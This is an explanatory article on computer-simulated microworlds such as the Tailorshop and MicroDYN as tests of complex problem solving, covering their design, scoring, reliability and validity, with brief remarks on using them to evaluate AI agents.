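# Microworlds as test environments for complex problem solving and for AI agents

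## What a microworld is and what makes one a good test

A microworld is a computer simulation of a small part of the world, such as a pond, a shop or a town, in which a test-taker acts repeatedly and sees the result of each action. Psychologists have used such simulations since the 1970s to study how people handle problems too complex for a pencil-and-paper test. In AI, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had already used the word for the toy domains of early programs. AI researchers now use microworlds to test agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions through tools or a body instead of giving a single answer.

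Suppose a player runs a fish pond from a screen with four numbers on it. The player sets two of them each round, the amount of feed and the strength of the filter. The other two, the growth of the fish and the waste in the water, the player can only watch. Feed makes the fish grow, but it also fouls the water, and so do growing fish. The filter takes waste out. Nine tenths of the waste present in one round is still there in the next. The pond is a story laid over a system that Funke (2001), in *Dynamic systems as tools for analysing human judgement*, sets out with bare letters, and two equations contain all of it (t is the number of the round):

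growth(t+1) = 2 × feed(t)

waste(t+1) = 3 × feed(t) − 2 × filter(t) + 0.5 × growth(t) + 0.9 × waste(t)

If a player starts with everything at zero, gives 10 units of feed once and then does nothing, waste rises to 30, then to 37 even though feeding has stopped, before it begins to fall. If the player instead gives 10 units every round and never uses the filter, waste is also 30 after the first round, which looks harmless, but it keeps rising toward 400. If the instructions call for growth of 20 and waste of 40, the only setting that holds the pond there is feed at 10 and filter at 18. The player never sees the equations and has to find this setting by trial and error. A program can play the same game by reading four numbers and sending back two. A run is one complete pass from the starting state to the end, by a person or a program.

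Two microworlds with identical equations can be quite different tests if their variables have different names and a different story. Researchers call this layer of names and story the semantic embedding, and Funke warns that it strongly influences how people approach a problem. Someone who keeps fish, for example, will guess at once that feed fouls water, but not if the feed is just a variable called A.

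### What makes a problem complex

Most psychological microworlds are meant to measure complex problem solving, which is the ability to reach goals in a system that has many linked variables, is partly hidden, changes over time and involves conflicting aims. *Complex problem solving* (Schoppek and Fischer, 2015) describes these features as uncontroversial among researchers, who agree much less about other aspects of the subject.

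The number of variables is the most visible of these features. The pond has four, while Lohhausen, a simulated town, had more than 2,000. With so many, the player's main job is to decide what to ignore. But a thousand unconnected variables would make a problem long and not very hard, and Funke prefers to emphasize the links between variables. Because of these links, no action has only one effect. Feed affects waste directly and again a round later through the fish, so the player needs some idea of what causes what.

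Because a microworld changes over time, the player also has to forecast. The pond keeps changing even when the player does nothing, and old waste lingers whatever the player does next, so the latest reading is a poor guide to the pond's future state. Gonzalez (2025), in *Complex Problem Solving and Dynamic Decision Making*, separates structural complexity, which is roughly how many elements a system has, from dynamic complexity, which comes from delays and from the way one choice alters the next. A system with few elements can still have a lot of dynamic complexity.

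When information is hidden, the player has to look for it and decide when to stop looking and act. Conflicting goals force the player to set priorities. For example, if the filter costs money, a pond owner cannot have fast growth, clean water and low bills all at once. Funke points out that these two features depend more on the experimenter's instructions than on the simulated system. The same program becomes an easier test if the experimenter shows the equations on the screen or asks only for growth.

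When a microworld's goal is vague, such as "keep the pond healthy" or "look after the town", the player has to work out what success would consist of before pursuing it, and the tester has to score an aim that the instructions never defined. Dörner and Funke (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving*, contrast vague goals with a matchstick puzzle in which the player must correct IV = III + III by moving one stick. The puzzle's goal is exact, and anyone can see when it has been reached.

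Dörner and Funke go further and include vague goals in the definition. They say complex problem solving also requires creativity, a wide range of strategies and some control over one's emotions, and that its solutions are often makeshift. The fish pond is still a microworld, but it does not meet their definition because a patient player can solve it by changing one input at a time. Researchers have long disagreed about whether such a small system can measure complex problem solving.

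### Between the laboratory and the field

Brehmer and Dörner (1993) make the standard case for microworlds in *Experiments with computer-simulated microworlds*. They present the method as a way out of the "narrow straits of the laboratory" that also avoids the opposite problem of field research, which their subtitle compares to a deep blue sea. In a classical experiment, the psychologist holds everything constant except one factor. If behaviour changes, the cause is clear, but the task is usually so bare that it is hard to say how the finding applies to running a company. A field study looks at a real company, but causes are hard to tell apart because prices, staff and weather all change together and nobody can replay the year with a different decision. A microworld brings the links, delays and side effects into the laboratory, in a system where the experimenter wrote every rule.

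Psychologists use microworlds for at least three kinds of research. In work on individual differences, many people play the same microworld and the researcher looks for how those who do well differ from those who do badly. In a case study, the researcher follows one player closely through a whole run to see how a plan forms and where it goes wrong. In an experiment, the researcher changes the system, for instance by lengthening a delay, and compares groups who played different versions.

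Dörner later qualified this optimism, objecting with Funke that not every simulation brings real complexity into the laboratory. They use three criteria from the psychologist Wayne Gray. A simulation is more tractable the less training a player needs before starting. Its correspondence is high when it covers many aspects of one real task, and low when it covers one aspect that many tasks share. Engagement is how seriously players take it. Calling a simulation a "microworld" does not establish how it rates on any of these criteria. Funke adds that results are hard to compare when every laboratory builds its own world, because a surprising result may come from what the experimenter varied or from a quirk of the simulation.

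### What a simulation holds constant

Standardisation means giving every test-taker the same starting state, rules, time and scoring. Each player of the pond starts with the same water, under the same two equations, plays the same number of rounds, and is scored by the same formula. A real pond, customer or market could not provide identical conditions twice, but an experimenter can reset a microworld and repeat the test with the same player or many others. The experimenter can also change one number in one equation without changing anything else.

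The computer also logs every input, every piece of information the player opened and the time taken over each decision, so a researcher can study how the player reached a result as well as the result itself. Players can see years of consequences in an afternoon. They can also try out bad ideas without harming real fish, which is often the quickest way to learn how a system works.

Funke (1998), in *Computer-based Testing and Training with Scenarios from Complex Problem-solving Research*, lists most of these as advantages for selecting and training staff, and discusses the drawbacks at about the same length. One drawback is that a simulation logs a great deal of behavioural data, and the psychological meaning of most of it is unclear. For example, a player who opens every information page may be thorough or lost.

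### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how similar a test-taker's scores would be if they took the same test again. If a player runs the pond well on Monday and ruins it on Tuesday, without having learned or forgotten anything in between, neither score is much use. Reliability is hard to check with people, because someone who has played once knows the pond. An AI agent can start each run with an empty memory, but its choices usually involve some chance, so a single run is a very small sample. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026), a paper on simulated buyers and sellers, notes that evaluations of agents often omit the repeated runs needed for error bars because they are expensive.

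Low reliability limits how well a test can predict other outcomes. In classical test theory, the correlation between a score and any outside measure cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.49 therefore cannot correlate above 0.7 with later success at work, however well its designers chose the task.

The joint standards of the American educational and psychological associations, quoted in Shepard (2016), tie validity to the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. On this view, nobody can certify a microworld as valid in general. The pond might be a good way to teach students about delays but a bad way to choose a farm manager.

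Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. If the pond microworld runs so fast that quick typists beat good planners, it is a poor test of planning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways a test can lack construct validity. The test can cover only part of the ability, or something irrelevant, such as fluent wording, can raise scores.

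Predictive validity is how well test scores predict results outside the test. An airline that selects trainees by their simulator scores can check a year later whether the high scorers became the better pilots.

Ecological validity is how far findings from a test situation hold in the real situation it stands for. For example, if managers ignore warnings in a simulated factory, do they also ignore them in their own? In *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) argue that psychologists use the term so loosely that it has become a way to attack other people's experiments. They recommend replacing appeals to "the real world" with a specific setting that researchers can check, such as night-shift staff at a trout farm during a power cut.

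A simulation that looks right still needs to be checked. Fidelity is how closely a simulation reproduces the real system, in appearance or in behaviour, and a simulation can be faithful in one but not the other. *A Framework for the Testing and Validation of Simulated Environments* (2020), a review of virtual reality in training and research, gives the example of catching a virtual ball, which has to move like a real ball but need not look like one. *Pitfalls in research on ecological validity of novel executive function tests* (2024) reports that researchers in clinical testing sometimes take a test's likeness to everyday tasks as evidence that it predicts everyday functioning. That likeness is a reason to expect the test to predict functioning, but only results from outside the test can confirm that it does.

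### Why control and realism pull apart

Gonzalez, Vanyukov and Martin (2005), in *The Use of Microworlds to Study Dynamic Decision Making*, concede "some unavoidable sacrifice of realism" when researchers bring dynamic systems into the laboratory. Part of the reason is that in a realistic system, players' actions change what happens later. If two people start with identical ponds and one overfeeds in the second round, by the tenth they face different problems, and their scores reflect different tests. A designer can prevent this by scripting events to unfold the same way whatever the player does, but then the test no longer measures how well the player controls the system.

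Realism also makes scoring harder. A little algebra gives the best setting for the pond, but once the equations contain thresholds and curves, even the developer may not know the best possible result, as Funke observed in 1998, and can then only rank players against one another. A rich simulation also needs a long introduction and a long run, which leaves time for fewer runs and so makes the estimate of a player's ability less reliable.

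A microworld can also leave out features of real life that affect decisions. The safety of a simulation is an advantage, but it also makes the simulation less realistic, because a manager who risks nothing may take gambles they would never take with real stock. Most microworlds also put one player in front of one system, whereas real managers must deal with colleagues. How much these differences matter depends on the use. A simple simulated pond is enough for a researcher studying how delays affect decisions, but probably not for an employer hiring someone to work on the farm.

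### Building one

Designers usually follow the same steps, though the details differ. In this example, they use those steps to turn the pond into a test for people applying to manage a fish farm.

1. Choose the real task and the use of the scores. "Managing a farm" is too broad. "Keeping the stock alive and the farm solvent for one season" is something an observer could watch a person do.
2. Select the variables. Working managers can say which quantities drive their decisions, perhaps oxygen, temperature and the price of feed, and the designer leaves out most of the rest.
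3. Write the rules: the equations, the delays, the chance events, and what the player may see. Some platforms make this fairly easy. Tremblay, de Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *CODEM*, describe an editor in which a designer sets variables, causal links, delays and hidden information without programming.
4. Set the goals and the scoring before anyone plays. If no best solution is known, the result of a player who does nothing, or who acts at random, at least gives a floor.
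5. Calibrate the rules against farm records, or let experienced managers play and point out where the water behaves oddly. For large domains nobody knows the true equations, and a plausibility check may be all there is.
6. Pilot the test on a small group. This is the stage for finding unclear instructions and loopholes in the scoring, for estimating reliability, and for seeing whether experienced managers outscore beginners, as they should.
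7. Compare the scores with results outside, such as how the farms of those who got the job did a year later.

The last step is slow and expensive, and it is the one that turns a plausible simulation into a test with known predictive value.

The same steps apply when the test-taker is an AI agent, but the rules also include the tools through which the agent acts and, often, a simulated user, which is a language model playing the customer or colleague with whom the agent talks. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), whether simulated users resemble the people an agent will meet in use is a separate validity problem. *When Guardrails Look Effective* cautions that an interactive environment partly creates the behaviour that evaluators later attribute to the agent. Calibration therefore has to cover the simulated user as well as the rest of the microworld.

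Piloting needs an extra check because an agent's training data may include a published test or its solution. Under a scoring rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), evaluators should test for other explanations, such as memorisation and plain instruction-following, before they credit a model with an ability. For the pond, that would mean changing the numbers in the equations and running the agent again.

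## Lohhausen and the Tailorshop, a simulated town and a simulated shirt factory

Lohhausen was a small computer-simulated town that each participant governed as mayor. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues published the full study in 1983. The participants were students with no special preparation. They governed for ten simulated years, which took about ten hours of real time, and their decisions affected the town's 2,000-odd variables.

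Much of what Dörner reported concerns how people go wrong. Dörner and Funke, in *Complex Problem Solving*, describe what Dörner called the "emergency reaction of the intellectual system". Under the pressure of a complex problem, players reflect less on their own conduct, act faster, take bigger risks and break more rules. They also replace several specific explanations with a single sweeping one and stop testing it. A mayor might decide, for example, that lazy factory workers cause all the town's troubles, and then read every new figure as confirmation. Later lists of errors in such simulations include reacting only to the latest reading and "thematic vagabonding", or hopping from one topic to the next without finishing any.

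Judging who had governed well was much harder. Funke (1993), in *Microworlds Based on Linear Equation Systems*, asks what a researcher would measure by adding up a town's jobs, energy use and money in the bank. He also complains that early studies often had small samples, were not replicated, did not control for players' previous knowledge, and gave players no chance to explore the system before they had to run it. A mayor who experimented to learn how the town worked could ruin it for the rest of the run.

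Dörner's group reported that conventional IQ tests did not predict how well participants did as mayor of Lohhausen. They said success depended on staying calm and being able to switch between analysing details and taking in the whole. Some researchers concluded that such simulations measure a separate ability, which they called operative intelligence.

A correlation of zero is weak support for that conclusion, because results that depend on luck, such as lottery winnings, don't correlate with intelligence either. To establish a new ability, a researcher also has to show that people who do well in one complex simulation do well in others, and that the scores predict something outside the simulations. Süß and Kretzschmar (2018) write in *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance* that the pioneers presented neither kind of evidence.

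### Inside the Tailorshop

Most of the later argument drew on a smaller microworld, the Tailorshop, which simulates a shirt factory. Dörner designed it with the help of a business expert, and it ran as a BASIC program in the early 1980s. Psychologists have used it so often that they call it the fruit fly of their field. Heidelberg University's page *The Tailorshop Simulation*, where researchers can download a version, lists studies of emotion, cultural differences, intelligence and job performance.

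The usual version has 24 variables. The player sees 21 of them and sets 12: the shirt price, the raw material order, wages, social benefits, advertising, repairs, the number of sales outlets (delivery vans in some versions), the shop's location, the number of small machines, the number of large machines, and the number of workers for each machine type. The player can influence the other variables, such as customer demand and worker satisfaction, only indirectly. The assigned goal is to make the company as valuable as possible after twelve simulated months.

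Studies differ in what happens before those twelve months. In *Predicting Complex Problem Solving Performance in the Tailorshop Scenario*, Brand, Todorovikj and Ragni (2024) let players explore for six months, then reset the shop and scored a new twelve-month run. This addresses one of Funke's complaints, because mistakes made while exploring don't carry over into the scored run.

For a long time few people knew exactly what the program did. In 2011 Sager, Barth and colleagues, in *Optimization as an Analysis Tool for Human Complex Problem Solving*, translated the old code into equations. Slightly simplified, the main ones for a shop with small machines in a suburban location are:

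satisfaction = 0.5 + (wage − 850)/550 + benefits/800

output = staffed machines × machine capacity × √satisfaction

buyers = 1.25 × (demand/2 + 280) × e^(−price²/4250)

next month's demand = advertising/5 + 100 × vans

Because output depends on the square root of satisfaction, doubling satisfaction raises output by only about 41 per cent. Price increases do little harm at first but more as the price rises. Advertising takes effect after a month, and spending more than 4,500 money units on it adds nothing. Production cannot exceed the raw material in stock, and sales cannot exceed the shirts on hand.

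The shop opens with ten small machines, each able to make about 47 shirts a month, but only eight workers, so two machines stand idle. It has 81 shirts and 16 units of material in stock, one van, and about 166,000 in cash. Suppose the player keeps the eight workers and sets the price at 50, the wage at 1,125 with no benefits, advertising at 2,000 and repairs at 1,000. Satisfaction is then exactly 1. The player orders just enough material to keep eight machines running, and does the same the next month. Without interest and the program's small random terms, the results for the two months are as follows, with money rounded to the nearest hundred.

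| | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shirts produced | 376 | 352 |
| Shirts customers would buy at 50 | 460 | 368 |
| Shirts sold | 457 | 352 |
| Income from sales | 22,900 | 17,600 |
| Costs | 15,300 | 15,100 |
| Change in cash | +7,600 | +2,500 |
| Change in company value | +5,900 | −2,400 |

The player made the same decisions in both months but got opposite results. In the second month, the shop had no opening stock left to sell. Its machines had worn because spending 1,000 on repairs does not keep up with their decay, and each could now make only 44 shirts. The worn machines were also worth less, which is why the company lost value while its cash grew. Demand had dropped too, because spending 2,000 on advertising was too little to maintain its initial level.

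Hiring two workers for the idle machines would produce 94 more shirts in the first month, and 91 of them would go unsold because only 460 customers want a shirt at that price. Spending another 1,000 on advertising would attract about 69 more buyers, but not until the following month. Hiring therefore pays only if the player has already raised demand, and a player who looks at one variable at a time will tend to conclude that hiring is a bad idea.

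Most players do badly. Of the 48 students whose runs Brand and colleagues analysed, ten made a profit and 15 ended in debt.

### Scoring a run

The natural score is the company's value at the end, since that is the goal participants are given. But one long run yields only one such number, and critics compare this to an exam with one question. The twelve months don't count as separate questions, because each month starts from the company's state at the end of the previous one.

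The first month is especially important. Brand and colleagues found that players made big changes at the start and only small ones afterwards, and that those who started badly rarely recovered. A rough measure of first-month prudence, the total a player spent on raw material and repairs, had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the result eleven months in. Players also learned little, and the maps they drew of how they thought the variables were connected were hardly closer to the real program after eighteen simulated months than before.

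In *Measuring Performance in Dynamic Decision Making*, Danner, Hagemann and colleagues (2011) looked for a better way to score a single run. They had 158 employees from firms around Heidelberg play the game. Each month's company value includes the previous month's, so the twelve monthly values are far from independent measurements. They tried the monthly changes instead, but these did not fit a statistical model in which every month measures the same underlying skill. Finally, they recorded only whether the value rose or fell each month, and dropped the first month. This trend score fitted acceptably, and they estimated its reliability across the eleven months at 0.96. On average, players increased the company's value in fewer than three of the eleven months.

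The 0.96 probably overstates the test's reliability, because it measures how consistent the months of a single run are with each other, and a shop deep in debt will keep losing money because of its opening moves. Correlations between separate runs are a better guide. In the study by Brand and colleagues, performance in the exploration phase had a rank correlation of 0.88 with performance in the scored run that immediately followed, which began from the same starting state. When Süß and Kretzschmar compared two runs with different starting values and economic conditions, the correlation was 0.67. Over one year it was 0.49. Players do perform consistently to some extent, but much of their consistency within an afternoon may come from repeating the same opening moves.

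The trend score can also penalize a sensible plan, because a player who invests heavily to gain more later may lose company value for some months and get a zero for each of them. In the two-month example above, the player would also get a zero for the second month, although the shop made money. Among the employees in Danner's study, the trend score and the total change in company value correlated at only 0.13, partly because a few players had extreme results. Studies that use different scores could easily reach different conclusions about who is good at the game.

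### Computing the best possible result

For decades nobody knew the best achievable result for the Tailorshop or some other microworlds, and some researchers doubted that the Tailorshop was mathematically tractable. Once Sager and colleagues had the equations, they could treat the game as an optimisation problem.

They used the records of 174 players. For each player and each of the twelve months, they took the shop as the player had left it and calculated the highest final value still possible, which meant solving 2,088 optimization problems. They called the result the "how much is still possible" function. If a player could still have reached 300,000 before the April decisions and only 280,000 after them, those decisions cost the player 20,000, regardless of how the company's value changed that month. The method therefore credits an investment that pays off later, which the trend score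 cannot do. It can also show which of the month's decisions caused most of the loss.

The highest value players could still reach fell, on average, from about 398,000 before the first decision to about 221,000 before the last. The program's formula values the shop at roughly 251,000 on the first day, so by the final month the average player could no longer get back to that value, even with perfect play. These averages are rough because the calculation allowed fractions of workers and machines, and because some of the players, in an experiment on emotion, had money added or deducted every month.

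Most of the benchmarks are not proven optima either. With one month left to play, a solver could find the provably best decisions in about three seconds, but with two months left it ran out of memory after seven hours. For longer periods, the team used faster methods that find good solutions without proving that they are the best.

The translation also revealed mistakes in the program. The formula for demand puts no limit on the effect of vans, so a player who bought enough of them could in theory make an infinite profit. None of the 174 players noticed. To get a finite answer, the researchers held each player's vans at the number actually bought and optimised everything else. Another mistake makes the wear on machines depend almost entirely on the number of small ones, so a player who owns only large machines can keep them in perfect condition for almost nothing.

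For most players, the new benchmark and the older scores gave similar results, because hardly anyone found the clever investments that the two would score differently. This agreement is reassuring about the old results, but it would not hold for players who practise a lot or have read the code. In *A Decomposition Approach for a New Test-Scenario in Complex Problem Solving*, Engelhart, Funke and Sager have since worked on a new scenario, where a designer can avoid such flaws from the start.

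### Intelligence and knowledge

Early studies disagreed about how intelligence relates to complex problem solving. A 1991 review by Kluwe, Misiak and Haider, which Danner and colleagues cite, found correlations from −0.52 to 0.46. Small samples alone would produce a good part of that spread, because with 30 players, chance typically moves a correlation by almost 0.2 in either direction.

In the more careful of the two studies in Süß and Kretzschmar, 137 students from 13 Berlin high schools took tests over two days in 1990. Each student managed two versions of the Tailorshop for twelve simulated months each, and the researchers combined the student's ranks in the two runs into one score. The students also took a long intelligence test with separate scales for reasoning, memory, speed and creativity.

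General intelligence, the average over all of these abilities, correlated with success at 0.22. Reasoning alone correlated at 0.34, while memory and speed had almost no correlation with success. The best single predictor was reasoning with numbers, at 0.36, or 0.43 after correction for measurement error. A broad intelligence score predicts success less well because it includes abilities that are of little use in a shirt factory, such as remembering lists.

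The paper gives two reasons why earlier researchers missed the link between intelligence and performance: a single run is too unreliable, and general intelligence is too broad a measure. In the paper's own data, breadth seems to matter more. If one run has a reliability of 0.67, the standard formula gives about 0.80 for two runs together, which should raise any correlation by only about a tenth. Moving from general intelligence to reasoning raised the correlation by half. Unreliability may have weakened correlations more in older studies with cruder scores. Both these data and a later meta-analysis contradict the claim that intelligence has nothing to do with success in such simulations. The meta-analysis puts the average correlation with general intelligence at 0.34 for large, realistic microworlds.

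Knowledge predicted success better than any of the intelligence scales. The students took a 25-question test on economics and, after a short introduction but before the scored runs, a longer test on the Tailorshop. One item falsely claimed that the price of shirts rises and falls by chance. Scores on the economics test correlated with success at 0.36, and scores on the Tailorshop test at 0.51. Once the researchers took knowledge into account, reasoning had no significant direct effect on success. Students who reasoned well tended to know more about the shop before the scored runs, and students who knew more tended to do better.

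This may be because good reasoners had picked up more economics over the years, or because they were quicker to work out, from the introduction and what they already knew, how such a shop was likely to behave. The study cannot separate these explanations, and both may be true. In either case, a realistic story lets the player's prior knowledge affect the score. If an employer uses the Tailorshop to select trainees, a candidate who has taken a business course has an advantage unrelated to any general ability to handle complexity.

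Prior knowledge may also partly explain why men have repeatedly done better than women in this game. Among Danner's employees, men increased the company's value in 3.6 of the eleven months on average and women in 2.25, though the two groups did equally well on a reasoning test and in a simulated space flight. Other researchers have suggested that women take fewer risks in the Tailorshop and so learn less from it. In the Berlin sample, however, the girls also scored lower on the economics test, which alone would put them at some disadvantage.

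The other study used FSYS, a simulated forestry company with 85 variables. The player manages five forests for 50 simulated months, planting, felling, fertilising and fighting pests. The developer tried to remove the advantage of prior knowledge by inventing names for the trees, pests and fertilisers and including an information system that supplies the facts a player needs. A professional forester would still recognise the type of decision but could not rely on knowledge of real tree species.

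The design largely worked. Among 152 students at the University of Magdeburg, success correlated at only 0.16 with scores on a test of real forestry knowledge, which was not statistically significant. Reasoning again correlated with success at 0.34. Working memory, the capacity to hold and process information at the same time, correlated at 0.32 but added almost nothing to a prediction that already included reasoning. General intelligence correlated about as strongly as reasoning this time, at 0.33, but the shorter test contained only reasoning and speed tasks, so the general score was mostly a reasoning score. Many of the students had missing data, and about half had taken a training course in problem solving between the two sessions.

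Players' knowledge of FSYS itself correlated with success at 0.51, the same as in the Tailorshop. But the students took the FSYS knowledge test after playing, so this result is harder to interpret. Knowledge may have led to success, or a thriving forest may have been easier to learn from.

### Predicting performance at work

To compare performance in the Tailorshop with performance at work, Danner and colleagues asked the supervisors of their 158 participants to rate each participant on five questions, such as how well the employee meets agreed objectives. The trend score correlated with these ratings at 0.19, so it accounted for a little under 4 per cent of the differences in ratings. It did not predict income. The total change in company value did not significantly predict the ratings or income.

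The correlation with the ratings rose slightly, to 0.22, when the researchers controlled for intelligence, and they conclude that the Tailorshop measures something relevant to success at work that intelligence tests do not. But their only measure of intelligence was a set of visual pattern puzzles, and scores on it were almost uncorrelated with the supervisors' ratings in this sample (−0.03). A broader test that included some numerical reasoning might have predicted the ratings better, and the Tailorshop might then have added less to the prediction.

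Kersting's 2001 study assessed police officers with short intelligence scales, two simulations including the Tailorshop, and tests of what they had learned about those simulations. It compared the scores with supervisors' judgements of the officers' job performance over 20 months. According to Süß and Kretzschmar's summary, these measures together explained 24.9 per cent of the differences in job performance. Intelligence explained 7.3 per cent that the other measures did not, performance in the simulations 3.9 per cent, and the knowledge gained from them 3.0 per cent. Two or more of the measures shared the rest of the 24.9 per cent.

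There is some evidence, from two quite different groups of employees, that adding these simulations to an intelligence test slightly improves predictions of job performance. It is perhaps surprising that performance in a simulated shirt factory helps predict performance in police work, since the Tailorshop does not closely resemble even management. Company executives spend more than 80 per cent of their time talking to people, while the simulated manager never speaks to anyone.

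### Is there a separate ability?

A score can add to a prediction without measuring a new ability. The extra 3.9 per cent in the police study might come from knowledge of economics, patience with computers, or kinds of reasoning that the short intelligence scales left out. According to Süß and Kretzschmar, a separate "complex problem solving ability" would need scores that stay stable over time, agree between different simulations, vary in ways that established abilities do not already explain, and improve predictions of real outcomes.

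The one-year stability of Tailorshop scores was 0.49, compared with 0.90 for reasoning. Intelligence and prior knowledge fully explained the stable part of the Tailorshop score, so none of it could be attributed to a new ability.

Agreement between simulations is even weaker. In an earlier experiment that Süß and Kretzschmar review, university students managed three simulations: the Tailorshop, a coal-fired power station, and a high-technology company with more than 2,000 variables. Correlations between their results in the three ranged from 0.22 to 0.38. Each simulation was considerably more reliable than that, so noise cannot fully explain the low correlations, and a good part of every score was specific to the simulation. Reasoning, general intelligence and creativity accounted for almost all of what the three sets of results had in common.

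Danner and colleagues have the best evidence for a distinct ability. The employees they studied also took the space-flight test, in which they had to steer a spacecraft and a ground vehicle to set targets. Success there correlated with the Tailorshop trend score at 0.31, and still at 0.20 with intelligence held constant. The remaining correlation could reflect a distinct ability, but the pattern puzzles were again the only intelligence test, and both simulations may draw on reasoning that such puzzles do not cover. Danner and colleagues say that their findings cannot settle the matter.

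Part of the dispute is about definitions. Kyllonen, Anguiano Carrasco and Kell (2017), in *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)*, distinguish two meanings of the term. If complex problem solving means whatever ability makes people's results on similar tasks correlate, they would class it as part of fluid ability, the general capacity to reason about new problems, alongside inductive and deductive reasoning. If it means success on any task that meets a list of criteria, such as many variables and hidden links, results on those tasks need not correlate at all. The term then describes a kind of work, as "emergency medicine" does, and fluid ability is a strong predictor of success at it, but not the only one. They also compared expert ratings of 691 occupations and found that jobs demanding more complex problem solving also tend strongly to demand more fluid ability, with a correlation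 of 0.86. This doesn't show that the two are the same ability, because a job can require both even if they are distinct.

Present evidence favours the sceptics, at least for large realistic simulations. Dörner could accept this and still defend Lohhausen, since the emergency reaction is worth studying whether or not the people who avoid it have a special talent. To show that such a talent exists, researchers would need each person to complete several large simulations more than once, a broad reasoning test, and a test of knowledge about each simulation's subject matter. The Berlin students needed two days of five to six hours each for a single simulation and its accompanying tests. Limited testing time is one reason other researchers turned to batteries of very small systems.

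## MicroDYN and PISA 2012, many small systems in place of one large one

The MicroDYN test uses a series of very small microworlds in place of one large one. Greiff and Funke introduced it in *MicroDYN* (2009) and planned for each person to work through 12 to 15 systems in an hour, at four to five minutes each. An hour is also about the length of a single session with the Tailorshop. According to *Assessing Complex Problem-Solving Skills in Under 20 Minutes*, most later studies used 8 to 11 systems.

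Greiff and Funke's main complaint about the older simulations was that each amounts to an exam with one question. Some researchers had tried asking several questions about one system. A German supplement to an early round of PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-old students, did this with a simulated space flight. But a student who misunderstands how the spacecraft works will get most of the questions wrong for the same reason, so the extra questions add less information than they seem to.

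When the systems are separate, a bad start in one does not harm performance in the next. Combining them can also make the test much more reliable, even if each system is a poor test by itself. By the Spearman-Brown formula, ten small systems with a reliability of 0.30 each have a combined reliability of 0.81.

Heidelberg University's *The MicroDYN approach* describes a search for what the developers called "minimal complex systems", the smallest systems that still have most of the features of a complex problem. This reversed a trend toward larger and larger simulations, some reportedly with 25,000 variables, in which nobody could say what the best decision was or separate a player's influence from changes that would have happened anyway.

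### A MicroDYN item, step by step

Every MicroDYN system follows the same general equation, which Funke had used for his experiments in Bonn since the 1980s:

y(t+1) = A·y(t) + B·x(t)

Here t is the round number. The list x(t) contains the inputs the player sets in that round, and y(t) contains the outputs, which the player can only watch. B is a table of weights for the effect of each input on each output, and A is a table of weights for the effects of the outputs on one another and on themselves. The fish pond has this form too, with feed and filter as inputs and growth and waste as outputs. The fraction of waste that remains from one round to the next, 0.9, is an entry in A.

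Suppose the player coaches a handball team and can set the amount of three kinds of training. The screen shows the team's throwing power, which starts at 10, and its exhaustion, which starts at 20. This is a simplified version, with invented numbers, of a real MicroDYN item that *Taking a Closer Look* describes. The names "Training 1", "Training 2" and "Training 3" give nothing away. Unknown to the player, the equations are:

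power(t+1) = power(t) + 2 × Training 1(t)

exhaustion(t+1) = 0.8 × exhaustion(t) + 3 × Training 1(t) − 2 × Training 2(t)

The rows of A are therefore (1, 0) and (0, 0.8), and the rows of B are (2, 0, 0) and (3, −2, 0). Training 3 has no effect. Exhaustion falls by a fifth each round if the coach assigns no training.

In the first phase, the player has about three minutes to explore. The player has to decide which of ten possible links exist: six from an input to an output, two between the outputs, and one from each output to itself. If the player sets all three kinds of training to 2 at once, power rises to 14 and exhaustion falls to 18, but the player can't tell which training did what. The better strategy is to change one input and keep the others at zero, which psychologists call VOTAT, for "vary one thing at a time". The table shows what happens if the player does this and resets the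 system to its starting values before each test.

| Setting | Power after one round | Exhaustion after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 at 2, the rest at 0 | 14 | 22 |
| Training 2 at 2, the rest at 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Training 3 at 2, the rest at 0 | 10 | 16 |
| Everything at 0 | 10 | 16 |

The last test shows that exhaustion falls from 20 to 16 with no training at all. A player who stops after the first three tests will see the same drop with Training 3 and wrongly conclude that Training 3 relieves exhaustion. The player should therefore compare each result with the last row, not with the starting values. Two units of Training 1 then add 6 to exhaustion, or 3 per unit; two units of Training 2 subtract 4, or 2 per unit; and Training 3 has no effect. In the equation, subtracting the result of the step with no input from the result of testing one input gives that input's column in B multiplied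 by the amount the player set.

One round with no input is not enough to find A. Exhaustion might fall from 20 to 16 because it shrinks by a fifth each round, or because the team's power lowers it by 4. A second round with no input distinguishes the two, because exhaustion drops to 12.8 in the first case and to 12 in the second.

The player records these conclusions as arrows in a causal diagram on the screen. The correct diagram has four arrows, from Training 1 to power, from Training 1 to exhaustion, from Training 2 to exhaustion, and from exhaustion to itself. In the version used in *Common Process Demands of Two Complex Dynamic Control Tasks* (Schoppek and Fischer, 2017), a diagram earns two points if it has no errors, one point if it has one error, and no points if it has more. A player who never tried a step with no input would probably draw an arrow from Training 3 to exhaustion and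 leave out the arrow from exhaustion to itself, and would earn no points because of these two errors.

In the last phase, the player has 90 seconds and at most four steps to bring the outputs to target values. Suppose the targets are 20 for power and 16 for exhaustion, and that no training can be set above 5. Setting Training 1 to 3 in the first step brings power to 16 and exhaustion to 25. Setting Training 1 to 2 and Training 2 to 5 in the second step brings power to 20 and exhaustion to 16, with two steps left.

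The player who skipped the step with no input believes that each unit of Training 1 adds only 1 to exhaustion and each unit of Training 2 removes 4. After the same first step, this player might set Training 1 to 2 and Training 2 to 3, expecting exhaustion of 15, and get 20. In a third step, the player might set Training 2 to 1, expecting 16, but exhaustion falls to 14, which is outside the permitted error of 1. Power is on target, so the player would get one point out of two if the phase ended there.

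### What makes a system hard

Funke observed in 1993 that people seldom leave a system alone, because they wrongly believe that they can learn about it only by acting on it. An experiment by Schoppek and Fischer suggests that this habit hurts performance. They had 165 people work on MicroDYN and on Dynamis2, a simulation built on similar equations that advances every second whether or not the player acts. People who did MicroDYN first did better in Dynamis2, but practice in Dynamis2 did not help with MicroDYN. The strategy that explained the benefit was to give the system a push, set every input back to zero and watch. The researchers had expected the explanation to be varying one thing at a time. They had not planned the analysis that produced this result, so another experiment should confirm it.

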